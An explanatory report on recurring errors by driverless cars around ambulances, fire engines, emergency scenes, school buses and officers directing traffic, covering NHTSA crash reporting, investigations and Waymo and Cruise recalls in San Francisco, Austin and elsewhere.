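# Driverless cars around emergency vehicles, buses and unusual roads: recurring errors and how developers respond

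## How a driverless car decides, and how its errors are investigated

A driverless car has an automated driving system that does all the driving within set limits, and no person has to be ready to take over. The system's hardware and software perceive the road, predict what other road users will do, and steer and brake. Several companies sell rides in driverless cars called robotaxis. Waymo, the largest American operator, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

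Driverless cars have repeatedly made the same kinds of error around ambulances and fire engines, emergency scenes, school buses, city buses and trams, difficult turns and closed lanes. In many of these places, a siren, a flare, an officer's raised hand, a school bus's stop arm or a line of cones temporarily overrides the ordinary rules of the road. A driver has to notice the signal and know which rule it suspends.

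### Driver assistance, driverless cars and operating limits

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 on a scale maintained by the standards body SAE International. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, uses the same scale. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver must stay engaged in the driving. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. A Level 3 car drives itself, but a human must take over on request. A Level 4 system does all the driving in certain circumstances, and anyone on board is a passenger. Robotaxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel are Level 4. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere.

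If a car on Autopilot hits a parked fire engine, both the system and the driver have failed, because the driver was supposed to be watching the road. Nobody in a Level 4 car has that job, so the explanation has to lie in the system, the limits its developer set, or advice sent by someone outside the car.

Those limits separate Level 4 from Level 5. A developer decides in which places, on which road types, at what times and in what weather the system may drive. Engineers call these operating limits the "operational design domain". Developers can widen or narrow them. In October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of service area within a week, spread over Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). In June it had restricted freeway driving because its software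 could let a car enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Such a restriction doesn't fix the software, but it keeps the cars away from the situation in which the fault appears.

Outsiders cannot always tell whether an error happened within the car's operating limits. The federal crash report form has a field for this, but NHTSA allows companies to claim the answer as confidential business information.

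### The companies

Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that it had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gives a target of 8,000 for the end of 2026. Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, builds a passenger carriage with no steering wheel. In July 2026 NHTSA allowed it to deploy up to 2,500 of them a year for two years (Fischer, 2026, *Green Lights and Red Flags*), but this limit doesn't show how many are on the road. Tesla sells driver-assistance systems to private owners and also runs robotaxis, so it files crash reports for both. Pony.ai is a Chinese developer with robotaxi services in several of China's largest cities. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi subsidiary, no longer carries passengers, but its cars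 were involved in some of the earliest disputes with San Francisco's fire department.

### One approach to a stopped vehicle

Suppose a driverless car is travelling along a two-way street at 30 miles an hour, and a large vehicle is stopped ahead with red lights flashing. The car's system repeats a series of steps many times a second, and each step can fail in its own way.

A driverless car's decisions begin with measurement. Cameras record colour and shape, lidar (a scanner that sends out laser pulses) measures distance, and radar measures distance and speed. Not all developers use all three; Tesla does without lidar. An object is *not seen* if the sensors miss it altogether, because something hides it or the readings are too sparse. NHTSA (2026) recorded that in January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran into a street in Santa Monica from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries.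 Cameras cannot see through an SUV, but there was a school within two blocks, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. This raises the question of whether the software should have allowed for a child it could not yet see, which would be a matter of prediction, two steps later in the process.

Most robotaxi developers also give the car a detailed map, prepared in advance, of lanes, kerbs, signals and speed limits. The software compares sensor readings with the map to work out where the car is and which lane leads where. The map shows the street as it was when surveyed, so if a road crew has since closed a lane, the car has an *outdated map* and the software must follow the cones instead. Developers can also use map updates to address software faults. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo's software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, and in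 April 2026 the company tightened its weather limits and updated the maps as a stopgap.

Next the software groups the readings into objects and gives each a type, such as car, lorry, bus, pedestrian or cone. Some objects also need a state, such as whether a school bus has its stop arm out, because the car should behave differently in each case. When the software detects an object but gets its type or state wrong, the object is *misclassified*. The car will usually still avoid hitting the object, but it can go wrong in behaviour that depends on the type or state. For example, it can unlawfully pass a loading school bus while leaving a safe gap on either side. In a July 2026 letter to developers, which Fischer describes, NHTSA complained that driverless cars were failing to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Smoke and fire are hard to classify because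 they have no fixed outline.

The system then forecasts where each object will go over the next few seconds. A vehicle stopped ahead may be about to pull away, it may stay parked, or its passengers may be about to get out and cross the road. An object is *wrongly predicted* when the software identifies it correctly but forecasts its behavior incorrectly.

After forecasting what other road users will do, the software has to choose an action, and the rules for that choice may conflict. The car should stop for a school bus with flashing lights, but it should also avoid impeding what Waymo calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. It should also stay on its own side of the line and not block a junction. If the software follows one rule when another should have taken precedence, the error is a *wrong rule given priority*. A change in one step can also cause the next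 to fail. In 2025, Waymo cars began moving off too early from stopped school buses, and the company traced the behaviour to a change in how its software predicted other road users. The new predictions made the car appear to be in the bus's way, so the software followed the rule against impeding priority vehicles instead of the rule to stop. Waymo gave this account in the filing that became NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

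The last step turns the chosen course into steering, braking and acceleration. It has no label of its own because it is seldom at fault in these situations. In Atlanta in September 2025, a Waymo stopped beside a school bus, then turned slightly right to clear the bus's front corner, left across the front of the bus, and left again down its far side. The car steered accurately and touched nothing, but it should never have begun the manoeuvre.

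This chain is a simplification, because developers increasingly train single networks that cover several steps. Fischer mentions a family of models from the chipmaker NVIDIA that link camera images, language and driving actions. It may be hard to tell which step failed in such a system, so the labels are best taken as descriptions of what went wrong on the road.

When the software cannot settle on a course, the car can stop and ask a person elsewhere for information or advice, which is called remote assistance. The person answers a question or suggests a route, and the car continues to drive itself. In remote driving, by contrast, a person at a distance controls the car. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports a Tesla crash that the company's filing classed as a remote operator collision. Remote assistance adds another possible error, *wrong human advice*. *Automated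 Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US accident investigator, describes an example in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus and sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

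### From crash report to recall query

No federal standard yet sets out how a driverless car must behave in traffic. One is in preparation, according to Fischer, and the Trump administration was working on requirements for on-road behaviour by July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Meanwhile NHTSA relies on the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, a general law that lets it investigate vehicle defects. A defect is safety-related if it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash, as NHTSA explains in *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). A manufacturer that identifies such a defect must report and remedy it.

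**Crash reports.** The steadiest source of information is the crash reports required by the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025. The manufacturers and operators named in the order must report a crash if the automated system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. The report is due within five days if anyone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person, if an air bag went off, or if a vehicle needed towing. Lesser crashes, mostly those with damage likely to exceed $1,000, go into a report due by the 15th of the following month. For driver-assistance systems, companies don't have to file monthly reports or report a crash just because a vehicle was towed. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

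The crash totals reported to NHTSA are a poor basis for comparing companies. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies do not have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive, so the agency does not adjust the counts for mileage. Operators of driverless fleets also receive data from their cars almost at once, whereas the maker of a privately owned car may never hear about a crash. A larger gap for errors around buses and emergency crews is that the order covers only crashes. If a car passes a loading school bus or holds up an ambulance, no report is required unless the car hits something or contributes to someone else's collision.

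A **preliminary evaluation** is NHTSA's first formal stage of investigating a possible defect. Before opening one, the agency's Office of Defects Investigation weighs how severe the hazard is against how often it occurs. Its generic scoring table also considers whether a typical driver or occupant would notice the fault, a criterion poorly suited to an empty robotaxi. An evaluation can start from a crash report or a news story. Waymo told the office about the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened and filed the required report five days later, and an evaluation followed. The evaluation behind NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) began with a media report of the Atlanta incident, in which nobody was hurt. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the investigators inferred that similar incidents had probably happened before.

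The office then sends the company a formal list of questions, such as the *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) that NHTSA sent Waymo in December 2025, and analyses the answers. It aims to finish within eight months, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. If it needs more tests or data, it moves on to an engineering analysis, which it aims to finish within 18 months. At the end of the process NHTSA can order a recall, but companies usually file one first. In 2019 the agency oversaw 966 recalls and needed only 88 formal investigations.

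A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy. The notice is called a Part 573 report, after the section of the federal regulations that requires it, and is due within five working days of when the company knew, or should have known, of the defect. It must cover how the company found the defect, which vehicles have it, what the risk is and what the remedy will be. A company that repairs the defect must still file the notice. During the school bus evaluation, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a software fix and, if so, whether it meant to file a recall.

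Repairs to privately owned cars start after the recall is filed. The maker writes to owners within 60 days and the owners take their cars to a dealer, though some never do, since no federal law requires it. A robotaxi company owns its cars and can send them new software itself, so Waymo was able to finish its school bus update on 17 November 2025 and file the recall, for 3,067 systems, on 10 December. A company can also file a recall before the permanent remedy is ready. When Waymo recalled 3,791 systems over flooded roads in 2026, NHTSA (2026) recorded that the permanent remedy was still in development and that every car had already received an interim remedy. Interim remedies are temporary measures, usually tighter operating limits.

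A **recall query** is an NHTSA investigation into whether a recall's remedy works. NHTSA normally judges a recall's progress by its completion rate, the share of affected vehicles that have been repaired. For a company-owned fleet, that rate can be 100 percent on the day the recall is filed, but it doesn't measure whether the new software works. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it was reviewing had occurred after the company declared the remedy complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

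Unlike NHTSA, the NTSB cannot order a recall or write a rule. It reconstructs particular events, determines their probable cause and issues recommendations to whoever could prevent a repetition. NHTSA investigates whether a product has a defect, while the NTSB can also examine other causes, including the actions of people around the product. The Austin case shows why that is useful. The car had stopped and asked a sensible question, but an agent gave the wrong answer, and a software update that corrects the ranking of two rules does not address the agent's error. The NTSB made both Waymo and the Austin school district parties to its investigation, which was still open when it published its preliminary findings in March 2026.

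## Giving way to ambulances and fire engines

An ambulance or fire engine on its way to a call depends on other drivers to clear its path. A driverless car fails to give way when it hits the emergency vehicle, delays it on the road or blocks it from leaving the station. Driving into a street where crews are already working and ignoring an officer's raised hand are separate errors with different causes.

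NHTSA's crash reports leave out delays to emergency vehicles, so the evidence for them usually comes from a fire officer's internal report, a bystander's video or testimony at a city hearing. Few of these sources record how long the delay lasted, and those that do measure it from different starting points.

### What giving way requires

To give way to an emergency vehicle, a driverless car has to pick out the siren from traffic noise with its microphones, estimate the siren's direction and distance, and find the flashing lights with its cameras. Its software then has to predict the route of a vehicle that may use the oncoming lane or go through a red light.

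Finally, the software has to choose where the car should go. On a narrow street, a car in front of a fire engine needs to pull over, but a car about to cross the engine's path should stay where it is, even on a green light. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, August 2017* (2017) describes an easy case. A Waymo was waiting at a light that turned green, but its software detected an ambulance approaching from the right, and the car stayed put until the ambulance had passed.

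Microphones can pick up a siren from around a corner, where lidar cannot detect the vehicle. Waymo (2026) places several around the sensor dome on its latest cars, in positions meant to help locate sirens and limit wind noise at speed. The company says its system can often tell which way a siren is travelling before the car can see the vehicle. *Detecting and responding to sirens* (Silver, Leigh and colleagues, 2025), a patent granted to Waymo, describes using several microphones to detect a siren and estimate its direction from slight differences in when the sound reaches each one.

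Engineers at Apollo, the driverless car programme of the Chinese company Baidu, published figures for such a system in *Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021). They fixed two microphone units, costing less than $100 each, to the rear of a car's roof. They put a siren on a second car that tracked its own position to within centimetres, then drove both through city traffic. The drives produced 20 hours of siren recordings labelled with the siren's true distance and direction, and the engineers added 10 hours of recordings without a siren. A neural network processed the sound half a second at a time.

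The network detected sirens well but was much worse at locating them. It detected 99.16 percent of sirens 10 to 50 metres away. Its accuracy over all the recordings, which also counts false alarms, was 94.4 percent, and this fell to 89.4 percent when a single network estimated presence, direction and distance together. The median error between 10 and 50 metres was 9.64 degrees in direction and 9.3 metres in distance. At 90 to 100 metres the average error in direction reached 59 degrees, so the software would detect a siren but could easily confuse the road ahead with a side street. A fire engine at 30 miles an hour covers 100 metres in about seven and a half seconds.

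Those results are five years old and come from cheap microphones, so a current robotaxi may do considerably better. But researchers still describe sound as neglected in driverless cars. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) notes that perception systems trained on data largely leave out sirens whose source is out of sight. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AcousticBEV*, call acoustic sensing largely underexplored. They built a microphone array that estimates the direction and distance of nearby moving vehicles from their sound, and collected just under 5,000 samples to train and test it.

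Driverless cars can also recognise emergency vehicles by their lights, which are sometimes the only cue because crews may switch the siren off, particularly at night. In *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection*, Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to look for lit blue lamps and ignore the rest of the vehicle, since the look of ambulances and fire engines can vary even between neighbouring towns. The roughly 3,000 training and test images came from YouTube videos of European emergency vehicles. On the test images, the detector reached 94.7 percent accuracy and found 94.1 percent of the lamps, and in road trials it worked at up to 70 metres. It would need adapting for San Francisco, where a fire engine on an emergency call shows a steady red light at the front.

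A car can detect a siren, stop, and still block the road. In ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department said that fire engines have ended up nose to nose with Waymos and that "the Waymo realizes our sirens are on but stops". Stopping is correct for a car waiting at a junction, but on a street with no room to pass it leaves the engine stuck, and better siren detection wouldn't fix that.

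In 2024 the inspection company TÜV SÜD assessed Waymo's programme for working with emergency services and found it consistent with industry standards, according to Waymo (2024). This finding applies to the programme as a whole and does not show how often the cars give way successfully. Waymo (2023) described encounters with active emergency vehicles as "incredibly common", so the cars could regularly block them even with a low failure rate.

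### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the night of 17 August 2023, a Cruise robotaxi entered the junction of Turk and Polk streets in San Francisco on a green light as a fire engine was crossing on its way to a call. The engine hit the side of the car and set off its airbags, according to CBS News, and the only passenger, a woman in the back seat, bumped her head. An ambulance took her to hospital with what Cruise called non-severe injuries. A firefighter at the scene said the car had not yielded. Police said the engine had its siren and lights on, including the red light at the front, according to Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023).

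Cruise published its preliminary analysis, *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023), the next day. Buildings at the corner hide the cross street until a vehicle is very close to the junction. The car's software identified the fire engine almost as soon as it came into view, and the siren as soon as it was "distinguishable from the background noise". But the engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get past the red light, which made its path harder to predict. The software recognised the risk of a collision and the car braked, but too late to avoid it.

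Each lane on a driverless car's map has a direction, so software that relies on the map will expect a vehicle in the oncoming lane to be driving away from the junction, but the engine was driving into it. Microphones would probably not have shown which lane the engine was in. With the Apollo system's median error, a siren 50 metres away could appear more than eight metres to one side of its true position, which is more than the width of two traffic lanes. By Cruise's account, buildings hid the engine until late, and the software then had trouble predicting where it would go.

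It is still unclear why the car did not slow down for the siren alone, because Cruise's post gives no times, speeds or distances. If the software recognised the siren several seconds before the car reached the junction, the fault lay in giving the green light priority over the siren. If it recognised the siren only a moment before the fire engine appeared, the fault lay in siren detection. Cruise said that the corner was difficult for human drivers too, and a driver with the windows up might also have missed the engine, but sirens are meant to warn people who cannot yet see the vehicle.

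To put the collision in context, Cruise also said its cars had recorded more than 168,000 interactions with emergency vehicles in the first seven months of 2023. This suggests that serious collisions were very rare, but Cruise did not define an interaction, and the figure doesn't separate encounters in which a car gave way from those in which it held up the crew.

A week before the crash, the California Public Utilities Commission had allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand their services in San Francisco. The day before the crash, the city had asked the state to pause that expansion. On 18 August the California Department of Motor Vehicles, one of the two state agencies that oversee driverless cars, said it was investigating "recent concerning incidents involving Cruise vehicles", according to Tech Brew (2023). It asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet. Cruise agreed, as KTVU's *Cruise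 will comply with DMV request to cut fleet in half* reported. This was a request from the state, although Fortune's headline called it an order from San Francisco.

In October 2023 Cruise updated the software of its whole fleet to handle emergency vehicles better, according to *Cruise Robotaxis Upgraded After Fire Truck Crash In San Francisco* (Dnistran, 2023). Cruise has since stopped carrying passengers, so the update has no long record on the road.

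### The Austin ambulance

On 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others at a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m., and police officers and paramedics responded within 57 seconds, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026). About eight minutes after the call, a Waymo stopped in the middle of nearby Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance.

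FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* gives Waymo's explanation. A rider had hailed the car near the scene, and as it approached the pickup point it "identified a road blockage and began executing a U-turn". An ambulance appeared when the car was halfway through the turn, and the car "briefly yielded and was assisted by a nearby officer". A bystander's video shows the car sideways across the full width of the street, creeping forward.

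Both descriptions can be accurate, because the car did stop for the ambulance, but in a position that blocked the whole road. Finishing the turn or pulling hard to one side would have made room, but the software did neither in time. This resembles what Elias described in San Francisco, except that here the car was already sideways across the street before the ambulance arrived.

The early reports differ on who moved the car. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), published the next day, described an officer talking to the company through the car's speaker, after which the car drove away. A week later, Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) reported that the officer had scanned a QR code on the car to reach Waymo's staff, switched off the automated driving and driven the car into a parking garage himself. The later version is more likely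 to be right, since Austin police also said at a city hearing in April that an officer had driven the car. If so, Waymo's remote staff did not clear the street, although the officer had to contact them before he could move the car.

Estimates of how long the blockage lasted range from "about a minute", in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), to the "few minutes" that police gave at the hearing. Most of the difference comes from when timing starts. The officer appears about 30 seconds into the video and moved the car within two minutes of arriving, according to the Texas Tribune. The car therefore blocked the street for up to two and a half minutes on camera, plus any time before filming began. The ambulance did not wait that long, because its driver took another route. Its total delay was the time it spent waiting plus the extra time the detour took, and the city has given no figure for either.

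A second obstruction became public on 29 April, when two city council committees questioned police, fire and ambulance officials. The officials said, according to the Austin Chronicle, that firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh streets minutes after the blockage on Nueces Street. Four to five Waymos then lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Officers and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, but the cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

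This is where the figure of "as many as five" Waymos comes from. It also appears in the title of a Spectrum News report listed in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1543* (2026), though the entry itself describes only the car on Nueces Street. The two obstructions happened on different streets, and the first car was already in a garage by the time of the second, so as many as six cars may have been involved.

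City officials also questioned why the cars were there. Austin expects companies to keep their vehicles about 1,000 feet from a major emergency. Roger Patterson, a commander in the county ambulance service, said Waymo's restricted area that night was "significantly smaller". Council member Paige Ellis said about half an hour passed between the dispatchers' request to stay away and the start of the restriction. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it set up initial avoidance zones as soon as it learned of the incident from the city, and enlarged them as the city clarified its scale. These statements can all be true if a small zone came first and the full one about half an hour later. A zone that small would have done little to keep cars out of the way of an ambulance approaching from several streets away.

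Waymo declined to attend the hearing. It said it had already given city and state officials a detailed, confidential account of the night, including lessons learned and planned improvements to its emergency procedures. The public therefore knows the company's explanation for the U-turn, but not why the software kept the car stopped across the street or whether Waymo has changed that behaviour.

### Blocked fire stations and measured delays

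San Francisco's fire department began recording its encounters with driverless cars before the Cruise collision. Mission Local (2023) published the 55 reports the department had by 8 August 2023. They cover several kinds of interference, and most date from May 2023 or later, when the companies were increasing their activity. An earlier department report, from June 2022, describes a Cruise car that went through a stop sign towards an oncoming fire engine and stopped in the middle of the junction.

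In several of the 2023 reports, the car was outside a fire station. On 4 May, a driverless car blocked a crew from leaving Station 36 on Mission Street for a rubbish fire. The firefighters got out but could not move it. It drove off by itself as they were reversing back into the station, after the call had been cancelled. Five days later, a Waymo pulled up behind a fire truck that was backing into its station on Webster Street. Waymo's attendant, reached through the car's window, could not move it, and the truck had to drive round the block so that the car could leave.

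The cases with the best records of timing involve Engine 2, on Powell Street. On 5 June a Waymo stood in front of the station while the engine was trying to leave on an urgent call, and the car took more than two minutes to move. Two days later a Waymo blocked the same engine for more than eight minutes before staff could put the car into manual mode and clear it. The firefighters were in contact with a Waymo employee both times, so most of the delay came from getting the car to move after someone knew about the problem.

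Developers ought to find it easier to stop cars blocking fire stations than to prevent collisions at blind corners, because a station stays in one place. They can mark its exit on the map as somewhere never to stop, so the car doesn't have to recognise a siren first. The repeat incident on Powell Street suggests that in June 2023 either the map had no such rule for that station or the car could not follow it.

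Driverless cars also delayed fire engines on the road. On 21 March 2023 a Waymo turned across the path of a fire vehicle with its lights and siren on, stopped abruptly and stayed there for about a minute. The same day, another Waymo moved over to let a fire truck pass and then, according to the firefighter's report, swung back and accelerated towards the truck's rear bumper. The software apparently either treated the encounter as finished or lost track of the truck while it was still alongside or just ahead.

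More recent delays are less well documented. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that a Waymo blocked responders for more than three minutes after a gas explosion in Dallas in June 2026. The longest delay on record was 40 minutes for one ambulance, according to the SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority. It happened during a citywide power cut in December 2025, when Waymo's remote staff were overwhelmed.

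The counts make it hard to tell whether the problem is shrinking. In July 2026 Elias said the San Francisco department had 31 internal reports, fewer than the 55 it had in August 2023, so the two totals must cover different periods or use different criteria. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had seen improvements over the previous couple of years. Austin's public list had 248 incidents with driverless cars by April 2026, but it mixes collisions, stalled cars and ignored officers, and the city does not verify the reports. Neither city has published how many emergency trips passed driverless cars without trouble.

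Officials are nevertheless acting on the reports they have. San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan is preparing a fee to recover the city's costs when a driverless car impedes an emergency response. In July 2026, NHTSA complained to developers about a pattern of interference with emergency crews, and Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking those crews, according to *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026).

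The effect on patients is the least certain part of the record. Robert Luckritz, who heads the ambulance service in Austin, said in March that he did not believe the blocked ambulance had "any impact on patient outcomes". His judgement is plausible because crews were already treating the wounded when the car got in the way. However, he said this before the hearing at which officials described ambulances queueing on Guadalupe Street, and the city has not published how long those ambulances waited or whether they were carrying patients.

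Jeanine Nicholson, then San Francisco's fire chief, said in KUNC's *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* (2023), "A fire can double in size in one minute." By that rule of thumb, a fire would quadruple during a two-minute wait, but the rule describes fires in general, and the reports from Powell Street do not cover what happened at the addresses Engine 2 was trying to reach. Working out the harm would require the dispatch times for each blocked trip, an estimate of how long the trip would have taken on a clear road, and the condition of the patient or building on arrival. Fire and ambulance services normally log dispatch times, but those in Austin and San Francisco have so far released only scattered examples.

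## Emergency scenes and officers directing traffic

Drivers must stay out of the area where crews are working at a fire, crash or crime, and obey any officer directing traffic. A driverless car makes an error here if it enters the scene, does not respond to the cones, flares, smoke or parked engines around it, or disobeys the officer. This error can overlap with failing to give way. For example, the Waymo that blocked an ambulance in Austin was turning round because it had come to a road blockage near the shooting.

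Cars with driver-assistance systems can fail at emergency scenes too, most dangerously by hitting a fire engine parked in a traffic lane. A manufacturer can reduce these crashes by improving the system's detection or by checking more strictly that the driver is watching. The developer of a driverless car has only the first option, because there is no driver to check. A driverless car can also cause trouble without hitting anything, for example by stopping in the middle of a crime scene and getting in the officers' way.

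### Why a scene is harder than a single vehicle

Often only scattered objects mark the edge of an emergency scene, such as a patrol car parked at an angle, a few cones or a hose across the road. Software can classify each object correctly and still miss that together they close the street. If it searches for a clear path, it may choose a gap between two patrol cars that is wide enough to drive through. A human driver would usually realise that the police had parked there to keep traffic out.

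The car's map is little help, since a scene can appear within minutes and spread as more crews arrive. The first crews may also start work before putting out cones, so the scene may have no marked boundary when a car arrives.

An officer directing traffic adds another difficulty, because a gesture can overrule the traffic light. The software has to distinguish the officer from other people on the street, work out what the gesture means and which lane it is for, and rank it above the signal. It also has to keep obeying a stop gesture after the officer's arm comes down, because the officer may turn away to wave on another line of traffic while the first still has to wait.

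Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that driving is social as well as rule-based, and that the social side was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis. He asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if an officer's detour leads onto a highway that the car is not allowed to use. The second question became more pressing in November 2026, when Waymo took its cars off US freeways.

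### Cars at fire and police scenes

Early on Friday 28 November 2025, a Waymo carrying a passenger came to a street in downtown Los Angeles that police vehicles were blocking and drove into what appeared to be a police standoff, as El-Bawab, Stone and Looft reported in *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff* (2025). A video of the drive appeared online the following Monday.

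In Atlanta in February 2026, a Waymo drove into an active crime scene and a first responder had to disengage its automated driving, according to a machine-written summary of TechCrunch's reporting (The Machine Herald, 2026).

The other case, from August 2025, involved a grass fire beside Interstate 280 near Redwood City, California. Highway patrol officers were directing drivers to reverse along the freeway, and a Waymo could not do so. A remote assistance worker called 911, and an officer then spent about 30 minutes moving the car to a park-and-ride lot. Unlike the cars in Los Angeles and Atlanta, this one was already in the traffic that the police were trying to clear. The officers' instruction also went against an ordinary rule of freeway driving, so besides recognising the gesture, the software needed permission to reverse on a freeway and a safe way of doing it.

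These cases cannot show how often such errors happen, because federal crash reports leave out incidents in which a car enters an emergency scene without a collision.

### NHTSA's letter of July 2026

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. NHTSA (2026) said it had documented multiple cases over several months in which cars drove into active scenes, blocked crews or failed to respond to signs such as flares and smoke. Morrison noted that human drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail. He named no company and gave no count of incidents, so outsiders cannot check how strong the pattern was or whether it involved more than one fleet.

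Morrison called the failure to detect and respond to these situations a "functional insufficiency". He did not define the term, but safety engineers use it for a hazard that arises because a system's design or performance is inadequate for the situation, even though nothing has broken. For example, a car's cameras may work perfectly while its software does not treat a line of flares as a closed road. Repairing the individual car would not help, because every car with the same software would have the same weakness. The label is not a formal finding of a safety defect, and the letter did not order a recall.

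He also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare or extreme "edge cases", the engineers' term for unusual situations at the limits of what a system can handle. The size of the fleets supports him. If only one in 10,000 of Waymo's roughly 51,000 daily rides in California came upon an emergency scene, its cars would still meet about five a day there. Developers can fairly reply that no two scenes have the same layout, which makes the problem harder to solve even though the scenes are not rare.

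NHTSA told the developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. It threatened to use its enforcement powers against developers that did not address significant safety concerns, but it set no deadline for a fix and no test for judging one. NHTSA said in its announcement of the letter, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, that it was working on performance standards and had begun drafting its first major safety guidance for driverless car developers since 2017.

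### Hand signals and the November 2026 recall

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026, according to a company statement quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other junctions under "manual traffic control", where an officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand.

The second recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. According to NHTSA's recall listing, as relayed by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面) in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a car that had stopped for an officer's hand signal might not stay stopped and could enter the junction without permission.

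Together, the two accounts suggest the following sequence:

1. The officer signals the car to stop, and it stops.
2. Something comes between the car and the officer.
3. The car moves into the junction, although the officer has not released it.
4. The car and another road user collide.

Waymo's software therefore recognised the gesture and obeyed it at first, but apparently let the order lapse too soon. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing lorry will normally wait, because the order to stop still applies. Neither account explains which rule then made the car move.

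A crash in Austin in May 2026 fits this description closely, although Waymo's report mentions neither a recall nor a hidden officer. According to the report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14977* (2026), a Waymo stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear, and drove in. An officer had directed another car to enter from the side. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the cars collided. The Waymo's recorded speed was 8 miles an hour. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed towing. Waymo also reported that the crash happened within its operating limits, so the company expected its cars to handle junctions of this kind.

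By January 2026, Waymo's software could already give an officer's directions priority over a traffic light. In Los Angeles that month, a Waymo approaching a green light slowed for a uniformed officer directing traffic from the edge of the roadway, according to the company's filing in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13664* (2026). The Waymo and an SUV collided, with the Waymo's speed recorded as 0 miles an hour.

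According to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the recall covers 4,488 cars with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, which appears to be the entire fleet. It applies to cars with software older than a release of 17 September 2026, and Waymo finished the update on 6 November. If the September release contained the fix, it took seven weeks to reach every car. If the Austin crash in May prompted the recall, the cars had also been driving with a known problem for about four months before that release.

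It is too early to tell whether the remedy works, because the whole fleet has had the update for only a month. NHTSA's doubts about Waymo's school bus remedy are a reason for caution.

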